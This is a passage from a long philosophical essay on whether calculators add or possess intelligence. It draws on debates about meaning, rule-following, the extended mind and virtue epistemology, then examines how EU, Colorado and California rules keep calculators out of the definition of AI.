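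So Dretske thinks the user does the adding, while Preston seems to think nobody does. Rapaport describes someone who never learned to add but follows written instructions for using a calculator. He says that she is adding by pressing the buttons, though she could truthfully say that she doesn't know how to add. This is awkward for the argument that the intelligence belongs to the user, because she has no faculty of addition for the calculator to assist. Preston avoids the difficulty by denying that any adding took place, but then he has to accept that correct sums can regularly appear without anyone or anything adding.

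He thinks people are tempted to disagree because calculators replace work that people used to do by thinking, and because most people don't know how calculators work. He points out that a car's engine management system is also a computer, but nobody is tempted to call it a thinker, because it didn't replace any thinking. This explains well why calculators seem clever and engines don't. It is less convincing about adding, since an engineer would readily say that the chip in the engine adds.

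Ludwig Wittgenstein asked in his notes on mathematics, "Does a calculating machine calculate?" Lupacchini (2026), in *Wittgenstein, Turing, and the Intelligence of Games*, quotes his suggestion that mathematical signs must also be "employed in mufti", meaning in civilian clothes. Signs belong to mathematics because people also use them outside it, for example to count sheep or pay for bread. Someone who only rearranged numerals by rule would be playing a game with signs. On this view, a calculator on its own only rearranges signs, and this becomes arithmetic when people use its answers to shop and build.

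Wittgenstein also wrote of Turing's theoretical machines, "These machines are humans who calculate." Lupacchini takes this as an insight into Turing's method. Turing had asked which processes a person can carry out when computing a number, and his machines were a description of those processes, written before anyone had built a computer. That makes it less surprising that a calculator's steps resemble a clerk's, but it doesn't decide whether the calculator is doing what the clerk did.

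### What a calculator has to do with numbers

Hauser thinks Dretske's argument is weakest when the symbols are numerals. Dretske holds that a symbol means something to a system if it is causally connected to what it stands for. The sight or sound of a dog can set off a person's belief that dogs are animals, but nothing like that sets off the same sentence in a computer's memory. Hauser replies that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, wrote books full of words for things she couldn't see or hear, and that it would be absurd to say most of those words meant nothing to her, though Rapaport notes that she still had touch.

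Numbers are different, because nobody can see, hear or touch them. Hauser suggests that the most Dretske can ask for is an ability to apply numerals to things, as in counting. Someone cut off from all outside sensation could still count her breaths, or the times she carried a digit in a mental sum. Hauser argues that if this gives her enough contact with numbers, then his calculator, Cal, has enough too, because it counts key presses and the number of times it repeats a step.

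Rapaport corrects him, because Cal responds to each key press but can't keep count. Rapaport offers another link, which he credits to the computer scientist Stuart Shapiro. Cal's buttons and display show numerals, its wiring contains patterns that serve as numbers, and Cal connects the two. It also connects the "+" button with an internal operation. Rapaport concedes that the internal patterns are arguably just more numerals, but says this isn't relevant. It seems relevant to Dretske's argument, because linking one numeral to another doesn't link either to anything in the world.

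Some devices have more contact with the world than Cal does. When a driver pays £20 in advance, a petrol pump can count the litres, multiply by the price and close a valve when the total reaches £20. Its numerals track real petrol and are used outside mathematics, yet the pump seems no more likely than a calculator to understand what £20 is. Dretske could say that the total still has no relevance for the pump, and Wittgenstein could say that only people take part in buying and selling. Either reply implies that contact with the things counted isn't enough.

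According to *Interpretational Semantics*, a chapter about how computers represent things, a device adds if there is a way to read its key presses and displays as numbers so that the display normally gives the sum. This doesn't require any contact. The device represents numbers because it adds, so it doesn't first have to represent them in some other way.

The chapter supports this with the example of a calculator whose 3 and 5 keys have had their labels swapped. A user presses the key marked 3, then +, 1 and =, and the display shows 6. She would conclude that the key was mislabelled, which makes sense only if it stood for 5 inside the calculator. So the symbols in a calculator have a role that doesn't depend on how we usually read them.

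This is a strong reply to Dretske, but it has limits. Two readings of the adding circuit work perfectly, and both meet the chapter's standard. The chapter also says that this kind of representation is very different from the content of a thought. Someone defending the calculator can therefore use the chapter to argue that calculators really add, but not that they mean anything by it.

### Using a person as a tool

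If the seven friends had sent their bill to a clerk, as Prony sent sums to his workers, they would have set the problem and decided what to do with the answer. The clerk might not have known that the figures were for a holiday. By the definition of a tool, they would have been using her as one, but she would still have done the division with a faculty of her own.

Something can therefore be used as a tool and still have faculties, so the third premise of the argument is false as it stands. Someone could repair it by saying that *mere* tools have no faculties, but they would then have to explain what a mere tool lacks. The fact that people use calculators doesn't explain this, because people also use clerks.

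The example of the clerk also counts against the idea that a result belongs to whoever wanted it. Once she has finished, the friends can say they found out what each of them owed, but not that they did the division. Perhaps "adding" covers both following a procedure and finding out a total. Someone who uses a calculator or hires a clerk only finds out the total, while someone working on paper does both.

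### Which sum is it doing?

Perhaps nothing about a mere tool itself determines what it is doing. Saul Kripke's problem seems to support this, since a calculator's answers fit "quadding" as well as adding. Kripke's own example, retold in *Kripke contra computationalism* (Feser 2012), is about a person who has never worked with numbers as high as 57. She adds 68 and 57 and says 125. She is sure that this answer fits what she has always meant by "plus", but her past answers also fit quadding, which matches adding for smaller numbers but gives 5 here.

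Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, uses a transcript of a lecture that Kripke gave in 1984 to explain how the problem applies to machines. The steps are roughly these:

1. A machine multiplies if it gives the right product for any two numbers. No real machine does, because its memory runs out. (Addition is easier. A simple machine that takes one column at a time can add numbers of any length, because it has to remember only the carry.)
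2. Up to some enormous number, the machine's answers also fit "nultiplication", which is like multiplication but gives zero after that.
3. We might say that the machine is multiplying because it would give the right products if it never ran out of memory or broke down.
4. But a machine has broken down only if it isn't doing what it is supposed to do, and physics doesn't say what anything is supposed to do.

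The fourth step matters most. Suppose the wire that carries from the ones column to the twos column has come loose, so the calculator displays 10 for 7 + 5. It now adds incorrectly, but it still follows the laws of physics. Raleigh, in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms*, finds the same point in Wittgenstein's example of a pianola, a piano that plays from a punched paper roll. We can't say that a hole means whatever sound it produces, because the pianola may be faulty, and to know that it is, we must already know which note the hole stands for.

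The designers' intentions determine which function a calculator computes. They meant it to add, so an answer that isn't the sum is a mistake. If an identical object had fallen from the sky, nothing would determine which function it computes. This seems to support the view that the calculator is a mere tool, since even the fact that it is adding depends on people.

But Kripke was arguing against the theory that a mind is like a program running on a brain. Brains break down too, and nobody designed them, so if a designer's intentions are needed to make something an adder, no brain is an adder. Some philosophers would say that evolution can give an organ a purpose without a designer. Burgess disagrees, saying that a Darwinian can tell us what a heart does but not what it is for.

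In *Can Calculators Add?*, Philip Goff is certain that he adds rather than quadds, and he concludes that his mathematical thought can't be reducible to the workings of his brain. A commenter on the post doubts that there is a fact about which operation either people or calculators perform, but thinks people differ from calculators because they have a general idea of addition and believe they are following it. Either answer would set people apart from calculators. Goff's requires thought to be more than brain activity, which is a large assumption to accept just to make that distinction. The commenter's assumes less, but it relies on an extra ability that people have rather than on the way they add.

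Even if designers gave a calculator its purpose, it also doesn't follow that someone else does the adding. The designer of an artificial heart decided that it should pump blood, but the heart does the pumping. Searle would object that pumping is a physical effect, like what a carburettor or thermostat does, whereas adding depends on what the voltages stand for. The two readings of the adder partly support him, because they leave open which numbers the circuit is adding, but it is adding on both readings.

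### Three stages of a sum

If neither being used nor having a designer makes something a mere tool, the distinction might depend on what the user still has to do. *The calculator analogy*, a paper on language models in education by Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, divides work with a tool into three stages. At the input stage, someone works out what the problem is and puts it into a usable form. The transformation stage turns the input into a result. At the output stage, someone interprets and checks the result.

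A calculator takes over only the middle stage. Voinea and colleagues argue that a language model can work at all three stages, because it can reframe the problem, carry out the reasoning and give an answer that already includes an interpretation.

The table adds two abilities to these stages: noticing errors and connecting one skill with others. It includes the clerk because a test she fails can't be a good test of having a faculty.

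| | Abacus | Calculator | Language model | Hired clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the problem | No | No | Often, given a goal | Able to, though her employer does it |
| Does the transformation | The user does most of it | Yes | Yes, or passes it to a calculator | Yes |
| Interprets the result | No | No | Yes, in words | Able to, if she knows what it is for |
| Notices errors | No | Only a few built-in kinds | Sometimes | Usually |
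| Connects the skill with others | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Setting the problem can mean choosing a goal or working out which calculation would serve it. Suppose a teacher tells a language model that she is taking 112 pupils to a museum in buses with 32 seats. She has chosen the goal, but the model can work out that it should divide. She would have to give the clerk a goal too, so getting its goal from someone else doesn't make a system a mere tool. We also can't require a system to be able to set every problem it solves, because Prony's workers couldn't have planned his tables of logarithms.

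When a calculator gives 3.5 for the number of buses a school needs, someone has to know that half a bus is no use and that the school needs four. A language model can say so, and if it has access to a booking system it can order them, which would put its numerals to use outside mathematics, as Wittgenstein required. Searle would object that "order four" is just more symbols to a program. On his argument, the model understands no more than the calculator does, however many stages it takes over. But accepting that means agreeing that no program is enough for understanding, which is far more controversial than the claim that a calculator is a tool.

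Noticing errors matters because, as Dretske wrote in 1988, "the capacity to get things wrong" helps to define meaning (quoted in Egan, *How to Think about Mental Content*). A calculator with a loose wire gets 7 + 5 wrong by its owner's standard. A person who forgets to carry also gets it wrong by her own standard, because she was trying to add, and she will correct the answer if someone points out the mistake.

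Many calculators show an error message when someone divides by zero because their designers anticipated that case. But if the teacher types 3.2 instead of 32, the calculator shows 35 buses without any warning. A clerk who knew what the figures were for would ask about it, and a language model might well do the same.

However, noticing errors can't be necessary for calculating, because a clerk who never spotted her own mistakes would still be adding. Nor is it enough for a faculty, because engineers could build a calculator that did each sum on two circuits and gave a warning if the answers differed. It would detect some of its own faults but understand sums no better than the ordinary model. The clerk's question about the buses, unlike that warning, relied on what she knew about children and buses.

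That makes connection with other skills the most promising of these tests, and the others partly depend on it. Like the friend who split the restaurant bill, the teacher uses her other knowledge to set up the sum and check it. The definition of a faculty also requires this connection. Unlike an abacus, a calculator has the ability to divide whenever someone switches it on, but it has nothing to connect that ability with.

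On this test, the calculator does the dividing but has no faculty of division. This verdict doesn't depend on whether the calculator's symbols have borrowed meaning, so it avoids the dispute between Dretske and Hauser. Other abilities matter here because without them the calculator can produce 3.5 but can't find out how many buses to order. Someone who cares only about producing 3.5 will see no reason to deny the calculator a small, isolated intelligence.

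A language model does much better on the same test. When it passes a division to a calculator program and then checks the answer, it is using the calculator as a tool, while the teacher may be using the model as one. So the same thing can be both a tool and a user of tools, as the clerk would be if the friends had lent her their calculator.

Voinea and colleagues point out that the user still has work to do. A calculator gives the right answer if it receives the right input, but a language model can answer a clear question with something fluent and false, so its user has more to check. If she checks the answer carefully, some of the intelligence behind the result is hers. If she copies it without reading it, she has contributed about as much as someone who sends receipts to an accountant contributes to the accounts.

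## When a tool becomes part of a person's own ability

It is easy to tell a tool from a faculty when the tool is lying on a desk. It is harder when its owner has carried it everywhere for years and uses it without a thought. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argue that a tool can then become part of her mind. (The two philosophers list their names in order of how strongly each believes this.)

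Clark and Chalmers begin with the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit the gaps below. Turning a shape in the imagination takes about a second, while turning it on screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. They then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does, and they think the implant's work would count as thinking. The button does the same job, so it seems arbitrary to exclude it just because it is outside the head.

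They draw from this the general principle that a job done outside the head is part of thinking if we would readily call it part of thinking when done inside the head.

Suppose a calculator's adding circuit were implanted in someone's head. Whenever she wondered what 34,957 plus 70,764 was, 105,721 would come to mind, much as 12 comes to mind when most adults see 7 + 5. People would probably say she had become brilliant at sums. By the principle, they should say the same if the circuit were in her pocket. But a sceptic could deny that the implant makes her brilliant at sums, because not everything useful inside a person's head is that person's thinking. For example, the visual system judges distances, but those judgements aren't the person's own thinking.

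### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is about belief. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook in which he writes whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is good, recalls the address and walks there too. She believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the note guides his actions just as her memory guides hers.

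They don't think that every notebook is part of a mind. They point to four features of Otto's:

1. Constant use. He rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
2. Easy access. He can get the information without difficulty.
3. Trust. He automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. Past acceptance. He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

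An accountant might use her calculator constantly, keep it within easy reach and trust it completely. But nobody has ever accepted most of the answers it can give. Clark and Chalmers aren't sure that past acceptance is necessary for belief. Without that condition, though, an accountant with an eight-digit calculator might already believe the answers to ten thousand trillion additions, which is absurd.

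It makes more sense to treat the calculator as an ability than as a store of beliefs. Someone who can add in her head can work out sums whose answers she doesn't already believe. Clark and Chalmers ask, "What if people always carried a pocket calculator, or had them implanted?" They answer that a calculator that was always available would be part of its owner's basic mental equipment. An occasional flat battery wouldn't change this, since brains also stop working properly when people are asleep or drunk. In 1998 this was mostly a thought experiment, but people who always carry a phone now have a calculator with them all the time.

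She also has the internet, and critics worry that her mind would extend to every reference work she could look up. Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would fail their conditions except for someone "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting". That now describes many people, who would therefore have beliefs about anything they could easily look up, such as the length of every river in Asia. *Extended Belief and Extended Knowledge* (2014) raises the same worry about knowledge. Requiring that a person has accepted the information in the past would prevent most of this, but it would also exclude ordinary beliefs that people picked up without noticing.

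### The pencil that thought 2 + 2 = 4

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which Clark is asked why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and answers, "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." Their point is that being closely linked to a thinker doesn't make something part of the thinking. The nerves that make a muscle contract, for example, are closely linked to the muscle but aren't part of it.

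In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark says the two critics seek "to refute, or perhaps merely to terminally embarrass" people who share his view. Their joke is less damaging to that view than it looks, because the mathematician's nerve cells don't think that 2 + 2 = 4 either, yet they are part of a thinker.

Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, call it "a wild idea" that using a calculator makes a mind "bleed out of one's brain into plastic buttons and semiconductors". They compare the calculator to a pair of lopping shears. A gardener and her shears cut branches together, but what happens in her muscles doesn't spread into the blades. They accept that thinking could have extended beyond the skull, just as some spiders begin digesting their prey outside their own bodies by injecting it with enzymes, but they believe that in fact it doesn't.

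Adams and Aizawa argue that thinking must involve meaning that doesn't depend on convention, and must work through the right kind of process. Otto's notes have meaning only by convention, and he has to find the page and read it, unlike Inga, who remembers. A calculator would fail these requirements for similar reasons.

Clark and Chalmers's principle requires more than a link between a person and an object, and Adams and Aizawa are right that a link isn't enough. Adams and Aizawa say that Clark would have to count a rock as part of someone's memory if she always carried and trusted it, but he wouldn't, because a rock stores nothing for her and so doesn't do the job of a memory.

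Whether a process meets Adams and Aizawa's requirement about meaning also depends on how much the process includes. The adding circuit's meaning is only borrowed, but the whole process of working out a bill includes the calculator owner's thoughts, whose meaning isn't borrowed. The two sides disagree about whether the circuit belongs to that process, so the requirement alone can't settle the matter. Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

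In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams and Maher (a different Adams) deny that the main argument for extended minds confuses being connected to a mind with being part of it. They propose that thinking spreads across a person and a device only if the whole system takes responsibility for what it means. By that standard, a calculator is probably not part of its owner's thinking, because only the owner can take responsibility for a wrong total.

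Sharing a notebook causes another problem. In *The Narrow Mind*, Gertler gives Otto a twin brother, Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's disease and uses the same notebook. If the notes are beliefs, the brothers share one and the same belief about where the museum is, and neither has special access to it. Gertler prefers to say that only what a person is thinking or feeling now is fully part of her mind. That excludes the notebook, but also nearly everything Inga remembers. A shared calculator is less troubling, because two bookkeepers who take turns with it share a way of getting answers rather than a belief.

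### Whose success is it?

Perhaps we can decide what belongs to a person by asking what she deserves credit for. According to virtue epistemology, a family of theories about knowledge, someone knows something only if she got it right through her own ability.

Clark's *What 'Extended Me' Knows* (2015) discusses an example by the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. A man called Temp reads the temperature from a broken thermometer, while a hidden helper keeps adjusting the room to match the reading. Temp is always right, but he doesn't know the temperature, because his success doesn't depend on any skill of his. Clark adds the case of a player who keeps hitting the bull's-eye with an intelligent dart that can find any target, so nobody who knew about the dart would admire her aim.

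A calculator seems similar to the intelligent dart. Yet someone who uses a calculator to multiply 347 by 957 surely knows that the answer is 332,079. So either she can know the answer while contributing little herself, or her ability can include the calculator.

A small contribution does seem to be enough in some cases. Pritchard imagines Jenny, who gets off a train in a strange town and asks the first person she meets for directions. That person deserves much of the credit for her knowing the way, but she does know it, because she would have had the sense not to ask an obvious tourist. Palermos (2011), in *Belief-Forming Processes, Extended*, supports the other possibility with the case of Travis, a blind man. A camera on his sunglasses records what is in front of him, and a device turns the images into patterns of touch on his tongue. After five years of practice he can walk confidently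 to a chair and sit down. It would be odd to say that the device knew where the chair was and Travis didn't.

Pritchard (2018) argues in *Extended virtue epistemology* that a device can become part of a person's ability if it is sufficiently integrated with her other capacities. Its results should inform the rest of her thinking, and that thinking should sometimes affect how she uses the device. She should also respond when a result conflicts with something else she believes.

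Suppose a shopkeeper is buying 19 boxes at £21 each and expects to pay about £400. If her calculator shows 3,990, she realises that she typed 190 by mistake. If it shows 399, she considers whether she can afford another box. After years of this she hardly notices the calculator, and it can be counted as part of her own ability. A customer who borrows it once to work out a discount has only used an instrument. Pritchard makes the same distinction for science in *Symposium on Pritchard’s Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge*. He thinks that successfully using an instrument isn't usually enough to make it part of the scientist's own ability.

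The calculator became part of the shopkeeper's ability because she connected it with what she knew about prices and boxes. Nothing inside the machine made the difference, since the customer pressed the same keys on it. This is why a calculator can pass Pritchard's test while having no faculty of its own.

Clark sees a difficulty here, because the checking that earns the shopkeeper credit for a right answer also seems to make the calculator less a part of her mind. People usually just remember, without inspecting their memories from the outside. If she examines every answer with suspicion, the calculator looks like a separate object that she handles with care. If she never examines any, it looks more like part of her, but it is hard to see why she deserves credit for being right.

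He answers that the checking can be unconscious. He favours a theory in which the brain constantly estimates how reliable each source of information is and gives more weight to the more reliable ones. He imagines a version of Temp whose helper takes Wednesdays off. Temp's brain picks up the pattern, and he stops attending to the thermometer on Wednesdays without noticing. Someone could come to distrust a calculator with a sticky key in the same way.

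Clark may not need this answer, at least for arithmetic. People often deliberately check their own mental sums, by redoing them or comparing them with a rough estimate, and the sums are still their own. The shopkeeper's check of 3,990 is no different, so it can't be what makes the calculator external.

### An abacus with no beads

Some tools become part of a person's own ability in a way that even Adams and Aizawa could accept. After enough training on an abacus, people can calculate without it by picturing the beads and moving them in their minds as they would on a real frame.

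In *Representing Exact Number Visually Using Mental Abacus* (2012), Michael Frank and David Barner tested whether these people really use a mental picture of an abacus. They compared children in India who had learned the technique with people who hadn't. Doing a separate task with words disrupted the trained children's arithmetic much less, as expected if they weren't calculating in words. The children also struggled with numbers longer than three or four digits. People can hold only about three or four objects in visual memory at once, so the children were probably storing each column of beads as one object. Practice alone wouldn't explain this limit, though it might have made the children harder to distract.

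Nobody can calculate by imagining a calculator, because someone who imagines pressing 7, +, 5 and = won't see 12 on the display unless she already knows the answer. An abacus user practises adding every time she uses it because she does the carrying herself, while a calculator user practises pressing keys. An abacus is therefore better than a calculator at becoming part of a person's own intelligence, even though it can't add.

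David Krakauer, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, distinguishes "complementary" artefacts from "competitive" ones. He calls the abacus complementary because people who have used one are better at arithmetic even without it. He calls the calculator competitive because it replaces a skill, and without it, its users may be no better at arithmetic than they were before, or even worse.

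Research in schools supports only part of this. Voinea and colleagues summarise four meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, on calculators and other computers in mathematics teaching. The average effects were small to moderate and mostly positive, with no general loss of skill. The results depended a good deal on the exam:

| Calculators in lessons | Calculators in the exam | Result |
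|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Very small gains, and no harm to learning |
| Yes | Yes | Consistent gains in calculation, concepts and problem solving |

The gains were largest when teachers designed lessons around calculators instead of using them for drills or to check answers.

So calculators didn't make pupils worse at sums, despite fears in the 1970s, perhaps because schools went on teaching written methods. But pupils showed very little extra skill in exams without calculators, which is roughly what we would expect from Krakauer's distinction. It is less clear how much of the improvement in exams that allowed calculators came from the pupils' own ability. A calculator alone could have produced the better sums but not the better answers about concepts, though it might have let pupils give concepts more attention.

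### Intelligence in a context

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully. They think it belongs to an agent together with its context, which can include tools, surroundings, other people and a culture. They therefore argue that an examiner who doesn't allow calculators is still testing the pupil together with her context.

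Barack and Jaegle explain the idea with a battery, a wire and a socket, which together will light any bulb screwed into the socket. None of the three can do this alone, so the disposition to light bulbs belongs to the whole system. They treat navigation similarly. Otto gets to a museum in Manhattan efficiently with his notebook. Without it he takes wrong turns, but he eventually arrives because the streets form a grid. A man with the same illness who has lost his phone in the woods can't get back to his car. Barack and Jaegle conclude that the ability to navigate belongs to Otto and Manhattan together, and also to the notebook when he uses it.

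On this view, a mathematics exam with a calculator is a different task from the same exam without one, and no single scale of intelligence covers both. Barack and Jaegle also conclude that artificial general intelligence is impossible in the strict sense, because nothing can perform tasks in general, apart from any context.

They raise a serious objection to their own view. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but the carbon dioxide in the air isn't part of the plant, so it is unclear why the street grid should be part of what is intelligent. They suggest leaving out anything that an agent needs for every kind of task, such as the oxygen Otto breathes. Oddly, this rule could include a calculator that someone used only for sums but would exclude a phone that she relied on for everything. Clark and Chalmers, by contrast, treated constant use as a reason to count a tool as part of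 the mind.

We also normally distinguish an ability from a chance to use it. A pianist on an island with no piano still has the ability to play. The man in the woods may likewise have lost an opportunity rather than some of his intelligence. Barack and Jaegle's examples show that a test score depends on the context as well as the person, but an examiner can accept that without agreeing that the context is part of what is intelligent.

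A calculator in a drawer performs no tasks. It needs power, someone to press its keys and a community that uses numerals. Barack and Jaegle hold that an agent must at least select actions based on its situation and rewards. A calculator receives no rewards, so it is presumably part of someone else's context and not intelligent by itself.

But on Barack and Jaegle's view, the calculator's owner isn't intelligent by herself either, so this hardly sets the calculator apart from her. The difference is that she counts as the agent, and they admit that they "presuppose the agent" when they decide what belongs to the system. If the calculator counted as an agent too, their definition would make it intelligent at sums when it is in an office with a clerk to press its keys.

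## How laws keep calculators out of "artificial intelligence"

A philosopher can leave open whether a calculator operated by a clerk is intelligent, but a bank that uses calculators to assess loans needs an answer if the law gives it extra duties whenever it uses artificial intelligence. The European Union provides a general principle that people must apply to each machine. Colorado and California instead list technologies their rules exclude, and both lists include calculators.

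### Seven elements

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, concern "AI systems". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the Act's definition into seven elements. The guidelines never mention calculators, but we can still check one against each element:

| An AI system… | Does a calculator meet this? |
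|---|---|
| runs on a machine | Yes |
| has some degree of autonomy | Yes |
| may adapt after its release | No, but this is optional |
| has explicit or implicit objectives | Arguably |
| infers from its input how to generate outputs | No, as the Commission reads it |
| has outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Doubtful |
| can influence physical or virtual environments through its outputs | Arguably |

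The Commission interprets autonomy broadly. It counts a system as having some independence of action if a person types in the input and the system produces an output that nobody specified. A calculator does this, but an abacus probably doesn't, because its user moves the beads and the Commission excludes systems that work only with full manual involvement.

Under the Act, an AI system "may" adapt after its release, so one that never changes can still be AI. Requiring adaptation would exclude calculators, but it would also exclude any language model whose weights stay fixed once it is on sale.

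The calculator's outputs don't clearly exclude it either. A sum isn't a recommendation or a decision, and it isn't quite a prediction, which the Commission describes as an estimate of an unknown value from known ones. But "such as" suggests that the list of outputs is incomplete, and a sum can affect the world, for example when it appears on somebody's bill.

The calculator's exclusion therefore depends on the inference requirement. Recital 12, an introductory passage that explains the definition, says AI shouldn't include systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". People defined the calculator's rule for adding, and the circuit just carries it out.

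To count as AI under the Act, a system must infer *how to* generate its outputs. The Commission takes this to be mainly about how people built the system, and whether they used techniques such as machine learning that let it work out a method. This resembles Chollet's view that the intelligence in a hand-written program is the engineer's. The Act's requirement is narrower than the everyday sense of inference, in which a calculator does seem to infer 12 from 7, 5 and a rule. It is also narrower than the definition the guidelines quote from an industry standard, which describes inference as "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises" and allows a rule to be a premise.

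### Doctors' rules and adding rules

The guidelines describe four groups of systems that fall outside the definition:

- Basic data processing, such as a database that finds last month's customers or an ordinary spreadsheet. A calculator clearly belongs here.
- Classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb that people have programmed. The example is a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to.
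- Simple prediction, such as using last week's average temperature to predict tomorrow's.
- Systems for improving mathematical optimisation, including some that use machine learning to speed up weather simulations.

The chess example is surprising because it means Deep Blue might not count as AI under the guidelines. Deep Blue beat Kasparov largely by this kind of search, and few machines have done more to make AI famous.

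Expert systems are a bigger problem. They apply rules supplied by specialists, and the Commission counts early ones for medical diagnosis as AI. Suppose doctors supply the rules that fever with a stiff neck may mean meningitis and that possible meningitis calls for urgent tests. If a patient has both symptoms, the program combines the rules and recommends the tests. People wrote these rules, just as they wrote a calculator's rule for carrying a digit, and both the program and the calculator produce results that nobody entered.

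The Commission could reply that an expert system keeps its medical knowledge separate from the part that reasons with it, so doctors can add a rule without rewriting the program, whereas a calculator has only a procedure. This is a real difference, but Recital 12 doesn't mention it when excluding systems based on human-defined rules. The guidelines later refer to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how these differ from expert systems that count as AI. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) had already warned that two programs could seem very similar and still be classified differently, and expected legal and technical controversy about inference.

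### Learning to add from two examples

Because the EU's test is about how people built a system, it can separate machines that behave identically. Imagine a program that starts with this formula:

answer = *a* × first number + *b* × second number

The program works out *a* and *b* from two examples its makers give it, 7 + 5 = 12 and 2 + 1 = 3. The only values that fit both are *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, so from then on it adds any two numbers correctly. It gives the same answers as an ordinary calculator, but it got part of its method from data.

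Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, offers a scale for such cases:

- Level 0: people specify everything.
- Level 1: people choose the form of the formula, and data set the numbers in it.
- Level 2: data also select among alternatives that people have prepared.
- Level 3: data build the structure itself, such as a tree of yes-or-no questions.
- Level 4: data also shape how the system represents its input, as in a language model.

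An ordinary calculator is at Level 0, and the program that learned from two sums is at Level 1. The calculator isn't AI on any reading of the Act that Poretschkin considers, but the status of Level 1 is unclear. Level 1 includes linear and logistic regression, two standard ways of fitting a formula to data. The guidelines say that such methods can infer but "do not transcend 'basic data processing'", yet according to Recital 12, the capacity to infer does transcend basic data processing.

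The dispute matters for credit scoring, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. Poretschkin describes two scorecards based on a public set of 150,000 borrowers' records. For one, software set the brackets for facts such as income and chose which facts to use. For the other, people did both, and only the weights came from the data. Given one borrower who had defaulted and one who hadn't, the first scorecard ranked them correctly about 85.2% of the time and the second about 85.0%. But the first is at Level 3 and fairly clearly AI, while the second is at Level 1 and may not be. A bank might therefore avoid the Act's duties by paying people to do what software would have done, with almost no effect on its customers.

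A finished scorecard is only a table of points. One in the paper adds 5 points for a monthly income of at least 10,000 and subtracts 13 for a single payment 30 to 59 days late. A clerk could total the points on a pocket calculator, however the bank arrived at them.

### Old methods and new dates

The Commission gives two further reasons for excluding a system, which are that people have used it in an established way for many years and that a basic statistical rule could perform as well. Neither is really about inference. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, objected to both when the guidelines first appeared in February 2025, and the July text kept them. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) calls the first reason "bizarre", because the age of a method should be irrelevant. The first reason also closely resembles the AI effect,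 in which a method becomes less likely to count as AI once people are used to it.

ICCL argues that the Act covers logistic regression used to help make decisions about people, and that the guidelines exclude it only when it is used to aid optimisation. Poretschkin leaves both readings open. The guidelines aren't binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice can settle this.

Practitioners also find the definition hard to apply. In *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of how practitioners classify their own systems under the Act, users often couldn't tell whether a system met the definition. Data collection ended before the guidelines came out, so the study can't show whether they helped.

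The Commission's 2021 draft of the Act was clearer about which techniques counted as AI, but its list was far too broad. It included statistical and optimisation methods as well as machine learning. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021) objected that this would make almost all software count as AI. Lawmakers dropped the list and based the definition on inference instead.

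The European Union amended the Act in 2026 but did not change the definition of an AI system, so the status of calculators stayed the same. The amendment mainly gave companies more time, postponing the duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027.

### Calculators by name

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205*, passed in 2024, also defined AI by inference, but it named calculators. Its main duties concerned "high-risk" AI systems, which make, or are a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions such as those about jobs, loans or housing. The bill excluded calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and other familiar software from this group unless they played either role in such a decision.

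That exception cancelled the exclusion, because it applied to any calculator that was a substantial factor, and only those calculators could have been high-risk to begin with. Naming calculators may have reassured people who used them, but it seems to have made no legal difference.

The act never took effect. Lawmakers postponed it to June 2026 and then replaced it, according to *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado Governor signed Act concerning the use of automated decision-making technology* (2026). It applies from 1 January 2027.

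The new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, regulates "automated decision-making technology" rather than AI. This covers any technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce information that helps someone make a decision about an individual. A pocket calculator fits that description if a loan officer uses it to divide an applicant's debts by her income. Here the list does make a difference, because it excludes calculators unconditionally. Spreadsheets are exempt only if they require human analysis and don't use machine learning or large language models.

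With the list, the loan officer doesn't need a theory of inference, but the list doesn't define "calculator". Lenders' websites already offer "affordability calculators", and a company could give that name to a program that decided who got a loan. A court probably wouldn't rely on the name, but it would then have to decide what makes something a calculator, such as doing only the arithmetic its user asks for.

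The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) cover technology that uses personal information and computation to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. They also exclude calculators by name, along with databases and spreadsheets, among other things, "provided that they do not replace human decisionmaking". As in Colorado's first act, this condition makes the exclusion nearly redundant. Businesses that use the covered technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027, according to the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

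The condition replaced a longer warning in the agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), which told businesses not to use the listed tools to get around the rules. Its example was a company that used an ordinary spreadsheet to choose whom to promote, by finding what its best managers had in common and then looking for the same characteristics in junior staff.

### One rule about rent

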